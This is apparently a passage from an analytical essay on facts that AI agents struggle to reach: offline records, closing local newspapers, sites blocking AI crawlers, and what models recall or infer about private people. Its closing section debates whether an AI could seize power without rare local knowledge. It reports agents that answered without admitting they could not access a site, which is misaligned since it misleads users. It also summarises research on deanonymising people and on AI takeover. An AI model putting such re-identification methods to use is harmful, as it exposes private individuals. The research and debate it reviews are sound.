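Many records exist only offline. A county office may keep older deeds in bound volumes, and a small court may keep closed cases in boxes. Local radio broadcasts leave no text to search unless somebody transcribes them. Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) describes public radio as a lifeline now at risk in rural areas and gives the remote Arctic town of Kotzebue, Alaska, as an example.

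The hardest facts for a search agent to reach are those that people know but have never recorded. Mother Jones' *American journalism is in crisis* (2026) describes a group of men in their late sixties who meet every week at the Corner Cafe in Elizabethtown, North Carolina, partly to discuss what is going on in their rural county, where local news has almost disappeared. A search agent can't find what they tell each other, some of which may be wrong. Residents can often reach such facts more easily than recorded ones, since joining the table at the café may be easier than finding an old deed.

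### The loss of local newspapers

Local reporters attend meetings, read courthouse files and ask people what happened, turning hard-to-reach facts into text that a search can find. In the United States, far fewer reporters now do this work.

In the United States, 170 local newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, or nearly three a week, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School. About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. The number of counties with no locally based source of news rose by 26 in a year to 238, about 8% of the total.

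Thirty of the closures were in Illinois. They left a 130-mile stretch across five counties in the south of the state with essentially no local journalism. The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional paper, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

New outlets have replaced only some of these papers. Medill counted 75 new outlets in the past year, most of them digital. The Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) reports that more than two newspapers closed for each outlet that opened. Press Forward, the nonprofit in the headline, has invested nearly $600 million in journalism organisations since 2023.

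A county can have a newspaper and still have little coverage of its institutions. *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026), by the communications software company Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News, analysed 4.2 million articles from January to March 2026. In 77% of counties, it found no article about education that named a local community, and the figure for health was 76%. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support of local journalism, so it has an interest in showing a shortage. The database may also miss weeklies that publish mainly in print, although a search agent would have little chance of reaching articles that exist only in print.

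Missing news coverage can have a large effect even when meetings are open to the public. Shelton (2026), in *Why Local News Still Matters*, recounts that no reporter covered the public meetings in Bell, California, at which city leaders raised their own pay. The city manager's salary had risen from $72,000 to $787,637 by 2010, when the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the raises. Before then, a person searching the web would probably have found nothing about them.

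Newspaper closures also affect what future models learn. If a town's paper closed in 2026 and its archive stays online, a later model may learn more about the town's 2015 council than about its current one.

### Sites that block AI programs

A local page can be in a search index and still be closed to AI companies. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay out, but the file can't enforce the request. Owners can also pay or ask a network company to block those crawlers.

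In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academic researchers, published an early count of restrictions on three large collections of training text, which *terms.txt* (2026) summarises. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost none to cover more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, the collection that Kandpal and colleagues used in their deletion experiment.

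Later counts vary widely because they cover different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) looked at the world's most visited sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites, including small ones, in five European countries, and a random sample of Slovak sites.

| Sites | Restriction | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 sites supplying the most training text, 2024 | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% |
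| Random sample from the same collections, 2024 | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% |
| 1,000 most visited sites, 2025 | Blocks OpenAI's training crawler | 25.2% |
| 100,000 most visited sites, 2025 | Blocks OpenAI's training crawler | 13.4% |
| German sites, 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.7% |
| Czech sites, 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.8% |
| Random sample of Slovak sites, 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 4.3% |

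Large sites restrict AI training much more often than ordinary ones, and the owners of small sites often haven't made the choice themselves. Lawenda attributes 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic to the default settings of web platforms and hosting companies. When a company switches the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites have it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch it on themselves.

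These low rates may understate how much local information is blocked, because a count of sites gives a hobbyist's page the same weight as a town's only newspaper. News publishers restrict AI crawlers far more than most site owners do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not. Lawenda cites 60.0% for reputable news sites with a robots.txt file and 9.1% for misinformation sites. If local news follows the same pattern, an AI company that respects these files could miss a newspaper's account of a local dispute but still collect rumours about it.

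Blocking training crawlers keeps a page out of a model's weights, but an agent could still open that page to answer a question unless the site blocks agents too. In 2025, fewer sites blocked agents than training crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 6.5% of the sites it examined blocked the program that OpenAI uses to fetch pages at a user's request, while 9.5% blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use to train models.

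Default settings have since begun to cover agents too. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, changed its defaults in July 2025. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that new sites would block training crawlers unless their owners chose otherwise. Lawenda describes the change as a question Cloudflare asks new customers, which leaves more of the decision to the owner. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that, for sites joining from 15 September 2026, the default would block both training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but still allow search crawlers. Cloudflare's notes for customers (2026) define agents as programs that act for a person in real time, including those that fetch pages for chatbots or operate a browser.

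This default would affect a new local news site that depends on advertising, but usually not a council's site, which has no advertisements. Publishers have a clear financial reason to accept the default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it benefits when publishers worry about these ratios.

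### What agents do when they can't read a site

An agent that can't read the best source may use a worse one without telling the user. *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 1,056 businesses. Half had websites that agents could easily fetch and read, and half had websites that were harder, for example because the text appeared only after a browser ran code or because the site blocked agents. The study matched the two groups on web traffic, how much models already knew about each business, and how widely other sites mentioned it.

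Four agent systems then gave almost 38,000 answers to questions about each business's prices, features and setup. For the easy sites, 78% of the average answer came from the business's own pages and 12% from web search. For the hard sites, those shares were 58% and 25%. The models' stored knowledge supplied only 7% to 10% of the average answer in both groups.

When agents hit a dead end on a site, they still answered in about 99% of runs. They acknowledged that they couldn't get access in only 15.9% of their answers about businesses with hard sites.

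All four researchers work at ora, a company that scores websites on how ready they are for agents, and they used ora's score to form the groups. They disclose this, but the company benefits if businesses believe the paper's conclusion that readability is "the strongest lever a business has". Businesses whose sites are hard for agents to read may also publish less, which would reduce the share of answers drawn from their pages even if agents could read everything.

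The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on sources. Finder and colleagues compared answers to the same type of question about the same business from the same agent system. Answers that used only the business's site got 48.3% of the requested facts right, while the others got 34.3%, mostly because they left more facts out. But accuracy was almost the same for businesses with easy sites (51.7%) and those with hard sites (49.8%). The researchers could grade only 131 businesses, too few to rule out a modest difference between the two groups.

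The businesses were mainly English-language software and commerce companies, with websites typically ranked around 126,000th in the world by traffic. Reviewers and competitors write about such companies, so an agent can use those pages instead. Almost nobody may have written about a village hardware shop or a town planning office. If an agent can't read its site, the agent will probably give a vaguer answer or one about a different place, though the study didn't test this.

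### Who decides a planning dispute

The answer to one local question can be spread across all these kinds of sources. Suppose a builder wants to put 40 apartments on the site of an old feed mill in Pellow, an invented American town of 6,000 people. The farmer next door objects because construction trucks would block her lane. The town's five-member planning board has the legal power to decide, but in practice it waits until the town engineer is satisfied about flooding, and he relies on a retired board member who remembers where the water went in past storms.

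| Part of the answer | Where it is |
|---|---|
| The planning board decides by majority vote | Town code, on an indexed page |
| The names of the five members | Town website, possibly out of date |
| The engineer's objection about flooding | Permit system, after a search by address |
| The owner of the building company | State business register, after a search by name and perhaps a fee |
| How many neighbours plan to object | Private neighbourhood group |
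| The farmer's right to use the lane | 1961 deed, in a bound volume at the county office |
| The board's habit of waiting for the engineer | Partly in old minutes, partly in members' heads |
| The engineer's calls to the retired member | Known only to the two men and a few colleagues |

An agent that could read only indexed pages would reply that the planning board decides. That is legally correct, but it leaves out the two people whose opinions settle most cases. If the agent could also read the permit system, it would find the engineer's objection, but it would have no reason to treat it as more important than the other letters in the file.

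The agent could learn more from old minutes. Suppose they cover 40 applications, and the board approved all 31 that the engineer supported and none of the nine that he opposed. This pattern could mean that his opinion decides the outcome, or that he asks the members what they want beforehand and writes his letters to match. To tell which, the agent would need to know about cases in which he and the board first disagreed, and they may have settled those by telephone.

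Interviewing everyone involved might not produce one answer either. The retired member might exaggerate his influence, while the board's chair might sincerely believe that she decides each case on its merits. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, argue that investigators who use public information now struggle to process and verify it rather than to get access to it. In Pellow, an agent would struggle to get the information as well as to process and verify it.

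### What new tools open and leave closed

Several changes are making local sources easier to reach, but each helps with only some of them. If the county scanned its deed books, converted the images to text and put them online, an agent could find the 1961 deed without anyone visiting the office. If the county put the scans behind a search form or a fee, the agent would still need a way to use the form or permission to pay. Old handwriting, torn pages and missing volumes would remain obstacles, and scanning can't reveal a habit that nobody wrote down.

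Transcription helps more with meetings and radio. Software can turn a recording into searchable text at little cost, and a full transcript shows how members argued, which short minutes usually leave out. In Bell, transcripts might have let someone discover the pay rises without attending, if the officials described them plainly. But a transcript may misspell an unusual surname, and a later search for that person would miss the transcript. It also can't include anything participants settled before the meeting.

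Licensing opens newspapers and archives to AI companies that pay for them, though it can't supply stories that nobody reported. It can also make access depend on which company's product a person uses. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that some sites, particularly news outlets, blocked all the well-known AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. Two agents could give different answers about the same town because only one can read its newspaper. A weekly with a single reporter may have nobody to negotiate such an agreement, although automated payment systems could make this easier.

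A shared public index could help with pages that commercial search engines neglect. Neophytou and Mitra describe the Open Web Index, an EU-funded project that lets others build search engines from its data. A university or regional government could use it to build a search engine for a minority language, though that search engine would still cover only pages that the project's crawler can reach.

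Agents that operate a browser can fill in forms, so they could open many property, court and permit records one case at a time. Cloudflare's new default would usually leave government record sites open because they seldom carry advertisements. However, some sites forbid automated searches in their terms of use, and others require an account in a person's name. The ability to fill in a form also doesn't give an agent the right to join a private neighbourhood group, whose members may have joined expecting only neighbours to read their posts.

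An agent that can make phone calls could reach some facts that exist only on paper or in someone's memory. A county employee might read out the clause about the lane from the 1961 deed, or mention that the hearing has moved to Thursday. Whether the call succeeds would depend on whether the office takes calls from machines and what its staff may tell a stranger. Pellow's engineer would probably confirm that he had objected to the apartments, but he would have little reason to say whose advice he had taken, whether the caller was a person or a machine.

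## What models know and can infer about people who are not famous

The engineer in the invented town of Pellow, like most people who matter in a small place, has no Wikipedia article and appears in few documents. A model can still produce information about such a person by recalling it from training, looking him up, or inferring things nobody has stated. For example, someone who asks about a town's only dentist might get her name from the model's weights, her opening hours from a search, and a guess about her age from posts she wrote under another name.

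Recall and lookup depend on what people have written about the dentist, while inference depends on how much she has written, what other traces she has left, and how much the model has learned about people in general.

### Recognising computer scientists by name

The best evidence on recall comes from the 345 questions about individual computer scientists in Li's test. He grouped researchers in publication databases by citation count and sampled from each group. For each person, he asked the model for their research subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work, and invited it to say so if it didn't know the person.

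The question has a second part because a model can guess a subfield. To earn a full point, the model must also give an item that matches a record of the person's work. Li left out machine learning researchers because training text contains so much of their work.

Three-quarters of the questions (259 of 345) were in the three hardest tiers. Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name the subfield and a real piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. These researchers are far better documented than most people, since publication databases list their papers, co-authors and employers. Models that often fail to recognise these researchers will probably recognise very few county clerks, though Li tested no local officials.

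Li observes that models can respond entirely differently to two researchers with similar citation counts. He says they reliably recognise researchers whose work has had a broad impact, but often miss those whose citations are spread over many incremental papers. He gives no recognition rates for this observation, which is in his introduction, so it is weaker evidence than his scores. It does fit Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a document helps a model answer a question only if it mentions both the subject and the answer. If a researcher's 1,000 citations are all for one system, many documents link her name to it, but if they are spread evenly over 50 papers, few documents link her name to any one paper.

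### When several people share a name

Li tried to avoid ambiguous names by excluding common ones, such as two-character Chinese names, and those with only a first initial. He then searched a database of authors for namesakes at other institutions who had at least 100 citations. The search still flagged 59 of the 345 researchers (17%), and he left them out of the final scores. It could not find namesakes who don't publish, such as a dentist or a sheriff.

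Shared names make both success and failure hard to interpret. A model that describes the wrong Maria Santos may have no information about the right one, or may have information about both and default to the more famous. The exclusions also mean that the test is least informative about people with the most common names, many of them Chinese.

### A false biography of a private person

A model may invent biographical details for a name it doesn't recognise. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Euronews (2025), it falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. But it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

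The true details made the story more dangerous, because a neighbour who recognised them might have believed the rest. An answer about a private person can therefore be partly right and still be unsafe to use. Public accounts don't establish whether the model had stored those details or guessed some of them.

In March 2025, noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The group argued that OpenAI had violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

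Ireland's regulator had taken the lead on the complaint by June 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case page. In a separate case, a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI for several alleged privacy violations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, GPT-5.4 still supplied details for some made-up subjects but often returned nothing about real people. Newer models may therefore invent fewer biographies partly because they more often return nothing about a person at all.

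### Naming someone from a description

A user may also have a description of someone but not their name. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often models could name the person, with and without search. (This is Tianshi Li, not Bojie Li, who wrote the researcher questions.) Wen and Li selected 822 people who had answered the public's questions on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. GPT-5.4-mini used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers.

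Without search, three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) correctly named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees. GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. With search, the five best set-ups each named 47% to 48%.

The strongest open models often used search to confirm a name they had already generated. Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result could have suggested it in 22.4% of all interviews, and only after a result had shown it in another 19.1%. When Wen and Li removed search, Kimi K3 still gave the right name in 81% of the first group of interviews, but in only 25% of the second.

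Finding the right page was the main obstacle, as it was in the audit of chatbots on BBC news. When the person's name appeared in the search results, models gave the right answer 91% of the time. But even the best setup found the name for only 53% of the interviews.

Wen and Li warn that their figures don't estimate the risk for the whole population. Every subject had sought public attention, and every interview drew on web pages that a search might find. They also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews with professionals, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. The gap between 48% and 3.4% doesn't isolate the effect of choosing people who had sought public attention, because the real interviews had no answer key and the researchers used a different model. It is still a strong reason not to apply the higher figure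 to ordinary people.

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had named the subject. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified 85% of the subjects, because ordinary phrases about a job and a project were enough to identify them. Telling the models to protect privacy cut their average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

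### Guessing attributes from a person's own writing

Models can infer personal details about the writer of a text without knowing the writer's name. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on comments by Reddit users, asking them to guess eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 guessed that the user lived in Melbourne, a city known for that traffic manoeuvre.

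Staab and colleagues randomly sampled 520 profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, but used only comments from 381 forums likely to reveal personal details. They read the comments themselves and labelled each personal attribute they could work out. The best model's first guess matched about 85% of these labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95%. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies that model as GPT-4 and puts its first-guess accuracy at 84.6%. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost about 1/100 as much as human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

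This result is dated, since much stronger models have replaced all nine, but people still cite the 85% figure, which covers less than it seems to. Eight attributes for each of 520 people made 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers could assign only 1,184 (28%). They rated 74% of those at the two easiest of five difficulty levels. More than a quarter of the assigned labels were for sex, which a model can often guess correctly without evidence.

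The labels were also the researchers' own judgements, which the users had not confirmed. The researchers could see the forum names, which the models couldn't, and could search the web for the hardest cases. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could usually reach the same conclusion as a careful reader when the reader could reach one, not that a model can work out 85% of anyone's private details.

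Newer work has the same selection problem. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four language-model agents that extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Its developers, Du and colleagues, searched LinkedIn manually when they tried to connect those attributes to real people, so the accuracy figure applies only to the attributes.

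### Why inference can succeed when recall fails

A model can infer a great deal about a person it recalls nothing about, because inference and recall need different information. It can recall that a certain user lives in Melbourne only if it has stored that fact, which may not appear in any document. But it can infer this from a comment in which the user mentions making a hook turn, if it knows that drivers in Melbourne make hook turns, which many documents mention.

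Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. This supports the view that the models inferred the attributes. The evidence for inference is less clear when models are asked to name someone, because Wen and Li found that models often recalled the name.

Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't fully explain their results, because allowing more reasoning improved them. But Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall facts they have encoded, so the improvement could come from either recall or inference.

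Inferences about a person still depend on the model's general knowledge, which is uneven. A model may infer that someone lives in Melbourne from a mention of local traffic rules or slang, but miss an equally revealing remark about a market day in northern Nigeria. The studies of Reddit users don't report accuracy by country, so they can't show how large that difference is.

### Linking accounts to named people

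Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could identify the person behind an anonymous account or find a named person's account. Most of their subjects had publicly linked their account to their name, for example by putting a LinkedIn address in their profile on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed the link and other direct identifiers, then measured how often a system could reconnect the account to the person. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's comments into two profiles and asked the system to match them.

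In the table, the hit rate is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identified, and precision is the share of its identifications that were right. (Researchers usually call the hit rate "recall", but it has nothing to do with a model's memory.)

| Task | Subjects | Candidates | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user | 338 who had linked LinkedIn | Open web | 67% | 90% |
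| Name an academic on Reddit | 25 with real names as usernames | Open web | 52% | 72% |
| Name a poster on a Reddit careers forum | 36 who had posted their LinkedIn page | Open web | 25% | 90% |
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | 987 who had linked the two | About 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a user's earlier and later Reddit comments | 5,000 active users | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
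| Match a user across Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An adapted version of an older statistical method found only 0.1% of the accounts at 99% precision when matching LinkedIn with Hacker News. The language models found 45% at the same precision, which is a real advance, although the paper's analysis of how success changes with the number of candidates gives 33% for the same pool and precision.

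A larger pool of candidates made the task somewhat harder. At 90% precision, the hit rate fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with about 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to 45% for a million candidates, assuming the trend holds beyond the range they tested.

The evidence comparing the agent with people is much weaker. Lermen and colleagues say their agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, for $1 to $4 per profile, but they didn't test investigators on the same profiles. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which human investigators spent about three hours per person searching the web for 50 respondents to a British labour survey, and correctly matched six of them to their anonymised answers. Buying commercial data raised that to 12. The task was too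 different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that people also fail most of the time when their subjects haven't publicised who they are.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than most, but note that several of their results agree across different designs. The careers forum may be a better guide than Hacker News to people who post ordinary things, since many of its users mentioned no employer or project in the text that remained after the researchers removed direct identifiers. But the forum supplied only 36 subjects, who had also chosen to publish their names.

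AI systems can identify people from their movement records, even if those people write nothing. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) tested a system on location traces from 43 cases, 25 of which contained enough information to identify one person. The system named the right person in 18 of those 25, and 18 of the 19 names it gave were correct. In the 16 cases where nobody could be identified, it correctly gave no name in 14. These results are good, but the sample was small and more than half the cases contained enough information to identify someone.

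### Locating photographs

There is much less evidence on what models can infer from photographs. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a trend from April 2025, when people uploaded pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT and asked where they were taken. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often answered correctly.

That account gives no number of photographs, error rate or comparison with people. The users also chose the pictures, and people are more likely to share a success than a wrong guess. The trend shows that the ability exists, but a reliable test would need to use randomly chosen photographs from many regions, including places with few images online, and count how often the model refused or named the wrong street. Mireshghallah and Li found that only 5.8% of the privacy research they reviewed dealt with indirect inference of this kind, which may explain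 why there is little such evidence.

Correctly working out where a photo was taken doesn't identify the person who took it. A picture of a courthouse car park may reveal the county, but not which of the people who work at the courthouse took it.

### Why accurate systems can produce mostly false matches

Most of these tests cover people the system can find. In a large population, most accounts may have no match on the list someone is searching, and the system could name the wrong person for each of them.

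Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = *mh* / (*mh* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*),

where *m* is the share of accounts that have a true match, *h* is the hit rate, *w* is the share of accounts with a match for which the system names the wrong person, and *f* is the share of accounts without a match for which it names anyone at all.

Suppose a system tries to match 100,000 anonymous accounts to a list of county officials, and 100 of the accounts belong to people on the list. It matches 60 of those 100 to the right official and five to the wrong one. It also matches 1% of the other 99,900 accounts to an official, which adds 999 false matches. Only 60 of its 1,064 matches are right, so its precision is 5.6%. In a test with only the officials' 100 accounts, the same system would have made 65 matches, and its precision would have been 92%.

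To reach 90% precision across all 100,000 accounts with the same hit rate, the system could wrongly name someone for only about one in 60,000 accounts without a match. It could instead answer only when very confident, but although this would reduce false matches, it would also miss more of the officials.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one of their systems could still identify 9% of the people who have one, with 90% precision. By their formula, that requires the system to wrongly name someone for at most about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so the system must have made no false matches at that setting. Zero errors in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be right. Their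 result is promising, but the sample is far too small to establish 90% precision for matches this rare.

They also argue that a well-calibrated system should make no more false matches on ordinary accounts than on their test accounts. Wen and Li's results give some reason for doubt, because models differed greatly in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it stated "high" confidence and 97% of the time when it stated "very high" confidence. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were right 99% of the time with search and 55% without it.

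D'Entremont and colleagues went beyond a selected sample and tried to find the Google searches of 98,501 named people in real data that Google must share with rival search engines under EU law. The data had been processed to protect users' identities. The researchers chose mostly speakers and other participants at public events in six countries, and used published information about them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and checked the proposed matches, but the researchers say it had no role in the design.

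| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Suspected match | 1,972 |
| Confirmed match | 93 |
| Wrong match | 1,118 |
| Unclear | 761 |

Between 4.7% and 7.7% of the suspected matches were right, depending on how one counts the unclear cases. D'Entremont and colleagues found 0.094% of the people they targeted. Human review raised the share of correct matches from 5.2% to 11.3%. Alphabet gave the team only totals, so they never learned which 93 matches were right.

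The low precision has other causes besides rarity. Each person's searches were divided into groups of at most three, which left little text to work from, and some of the people targeted may not have been in the data. Even a search for 125 famous people produced no suspected matches, because the public knew a lot about them but not what they typed into a search engine.

Low precision is less of a problem for someone who is looking for one person and can check each candidate than for someone who acts on a thousand unverified names. Each confirmed match took only about three hours of work, including planning.

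### People and relations that leave little trace

The studies give the least information about people who write little. In the test on Reddit film forums, the system found 48% of users who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both profiles, at 90% precision, but only 3.1% of those who had one film in common. Nearly half of the users had only one film in common, and the researchers excluded anyone with none. For the test on earlier and later comments, they required at least 200 comments over at least three years. Both tests therefore excluded people who have never posted anything.

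Relations between people are harder to infer than attributes. From an official's posts, a model might guess her age, her town and her political views, but it has much less evidence about whether the sheriff owes her a favour. General knowledge suggests that officials in a small county often help each other, but that applies to every pair of officials. If the only evidence of the favour is an unrecorded conversation, more public text about either person may not help.

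Private records could reveal much more, and the main obstacle to using them would be getting access. Staab and colleagues point out that someone could apply the same kind of inference to internal messages. In a town hall's email, for example, a model might detect that the engineer always writes to one retired board member before he submits a report.

Most of these tests also leave out the advantage of already knowing the person. D'Entremont and colleagues describe an exercise in which staff of Britain's Office for National Statistics tried to recognise people in published results of the 2021 census. The staff made 81 claims, 59 of them about family and friends, and 40 of the 81 were right. The search-data study excluded friends and relatives for ethical reasons, so it can't show how many people a model could identify with help from someone who knows them.

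## The dispute over whether power requires rare knowledge in advance

Models know little about most county clerks, small towns and private people, and nobody has written down some of what matters about them. A sceptic could conclude that an AI system would therefore have trouble gaining or using power. The argument runs as follows:

1. People exercise power through particular people and sites, such as the clerk who runs a county's elections or the building that houses a company's servers.
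2. Anyone who wants to act effectively through those people and sites has to know facts about them.
3. Many of those facts appear rarely in text, or not at all.
4. Therefore, a system trained on text lacks something that power requires.

The best-known writers on whether AI could gain power hardly discuss obscure facts, so applying their work to this argument usually takes some inference.

### From "rare in training data" to "unavailable"

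In the conclusion, "lacks" can mean that the facts are missing from the model's weights when it starts work, or that the system can't get them by the time it has to act. The premises support only the first, weaker claim. A new employee also starts without knowing who really makes the decisions in the office, but usually finds out.

In Pellow, the invented town with the planning dispute, the 1961 deed to the farmer's lane is not in the training data, but a county employee could read it out over the phone. The engineer's private calls to a retired board member are not in the data either, and they would be much harder to find out about. A closed-book test would not distinguish between these two facts.

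The sceptic can reach the stronger conclusion only by also assuming that the system can't obtain the facts in time with the resources it has. Most of the dispute is about whether this is true. But a system may not find facts even when they are available. The chatbots in the BBC audit missed many details that the BBC had published that same day.

### How much particular knowledge power needs

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". By that definition, a company that changes a default setting on a billion phones exercises power over people it knows nothing about. A central bank could stop the Pellow apartments by raising interest rates, even if nobody at the bank had heard of Pellow. Both institutions still act through particular people and sites, but relatively few, and they already employ most of those people.

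The need for particular knowledge also depends on how much choice an actor has. Someone who wants to change how one county counts its votes has to deal with that county's clerk, even if no one has written much about her. A buyer looking for a warehouse, however, can consider thousands and pick one with clear records and a willing seller. The argument that power requires rare knowledge in advance is therefore much stronger for aims that depend on one irreplaceable person or place.

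Running things usually takes more local knowledge than stopping them. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that grand state plans often failed because planners ignored the tacit, practical knowledge of people on the spot, which he called *mētis*. In one of his examples, a ship's captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but near port hands over to a harbour pilot who knows the local currents, sandbars and traffic. In another, workers on a work-to-rule strike bring a business almost to a halt by following its written rules exactly, because the business depends on shortcuts that the rules leave out.

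Scott was writing about states, and Friedrich Hayek had earlier made a related argument about dispersed knowledge in economies. Applied to AI, Scott's account suggests that a system that knew ports, farms and power stations only from documents would have trouble keeping them running. It gives much less reason to think the system would have trouble shutting them down.

### Doubts that intelligence brings power

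In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that AI could become far more capable than people and take control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over their surroundings. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that an advanced computer might compare with a person as an elephant does with a mouse.

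Davis doesn't mention rare or local knowledge in his review. In one passage he assumes that an advanced AI would know all about a chosen set of admirable dead people because it had read their biographies on the web. Such people are among the best documented. Davis doubts that extra intelligence would bring much extra power, and missing local knowledge could be one reason, but that is an inference he doesn't make.

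*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, objects that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims. For instance, Bostrom never writes that intelligence can produce "omnipotence". The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Davis's question about the elephant, because a system far short of omnipotence could still overpower its opponents, and a very intelligent one could gain little power.

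Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the sceptical argument. They write that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down", let alone in a form that a system could learn passively. AI developers will therefore have to learn from experience separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy concerns slow this further, because organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies. A system may have to experiment on people to learn things nobody knows yet, such as the effects of a new economic policy, and societies limit how fast such experiments can be done.

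Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to explain why useful AI products will take decades to arrive. They don't discuss how an AI system might seize power, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. Their reasoning also implies that a system can acquire tacit knowledge, given enough time and access. It supports the claim that this is slow, but the sceptic must also show that the knowledge would come too late to help a system seize power.

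In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Local knowledge, which is not their example, fits this description well because a system could improve its design and still not know who the Pellow engineer phones.

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained forecasters, especially in teams with simple software, already come close to the lowest error that the available data allow. Better data, such as better polls, would lower that limit.

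Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagrees. He argues that people didn't evolve to win forecasting contests, so there's no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human forecasting ability comes from training and tools, which keep improving, and has little to do with biology.

The same disagreement applies to forecasts about small places, such as how Pellow's planning board will vote. If forecasters already get nearly everything they can from the published minutes, a more intelligent system will predict the vote little better than a careful outsider, and both will do worse than someone who knows about the engineer. If the minutes contain patterns that people overlook, better reasoning could make up for some of the missing knowledge, as it does when a model works out someone's city from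 an offhand remark about traffic.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Karnofsky's numbers

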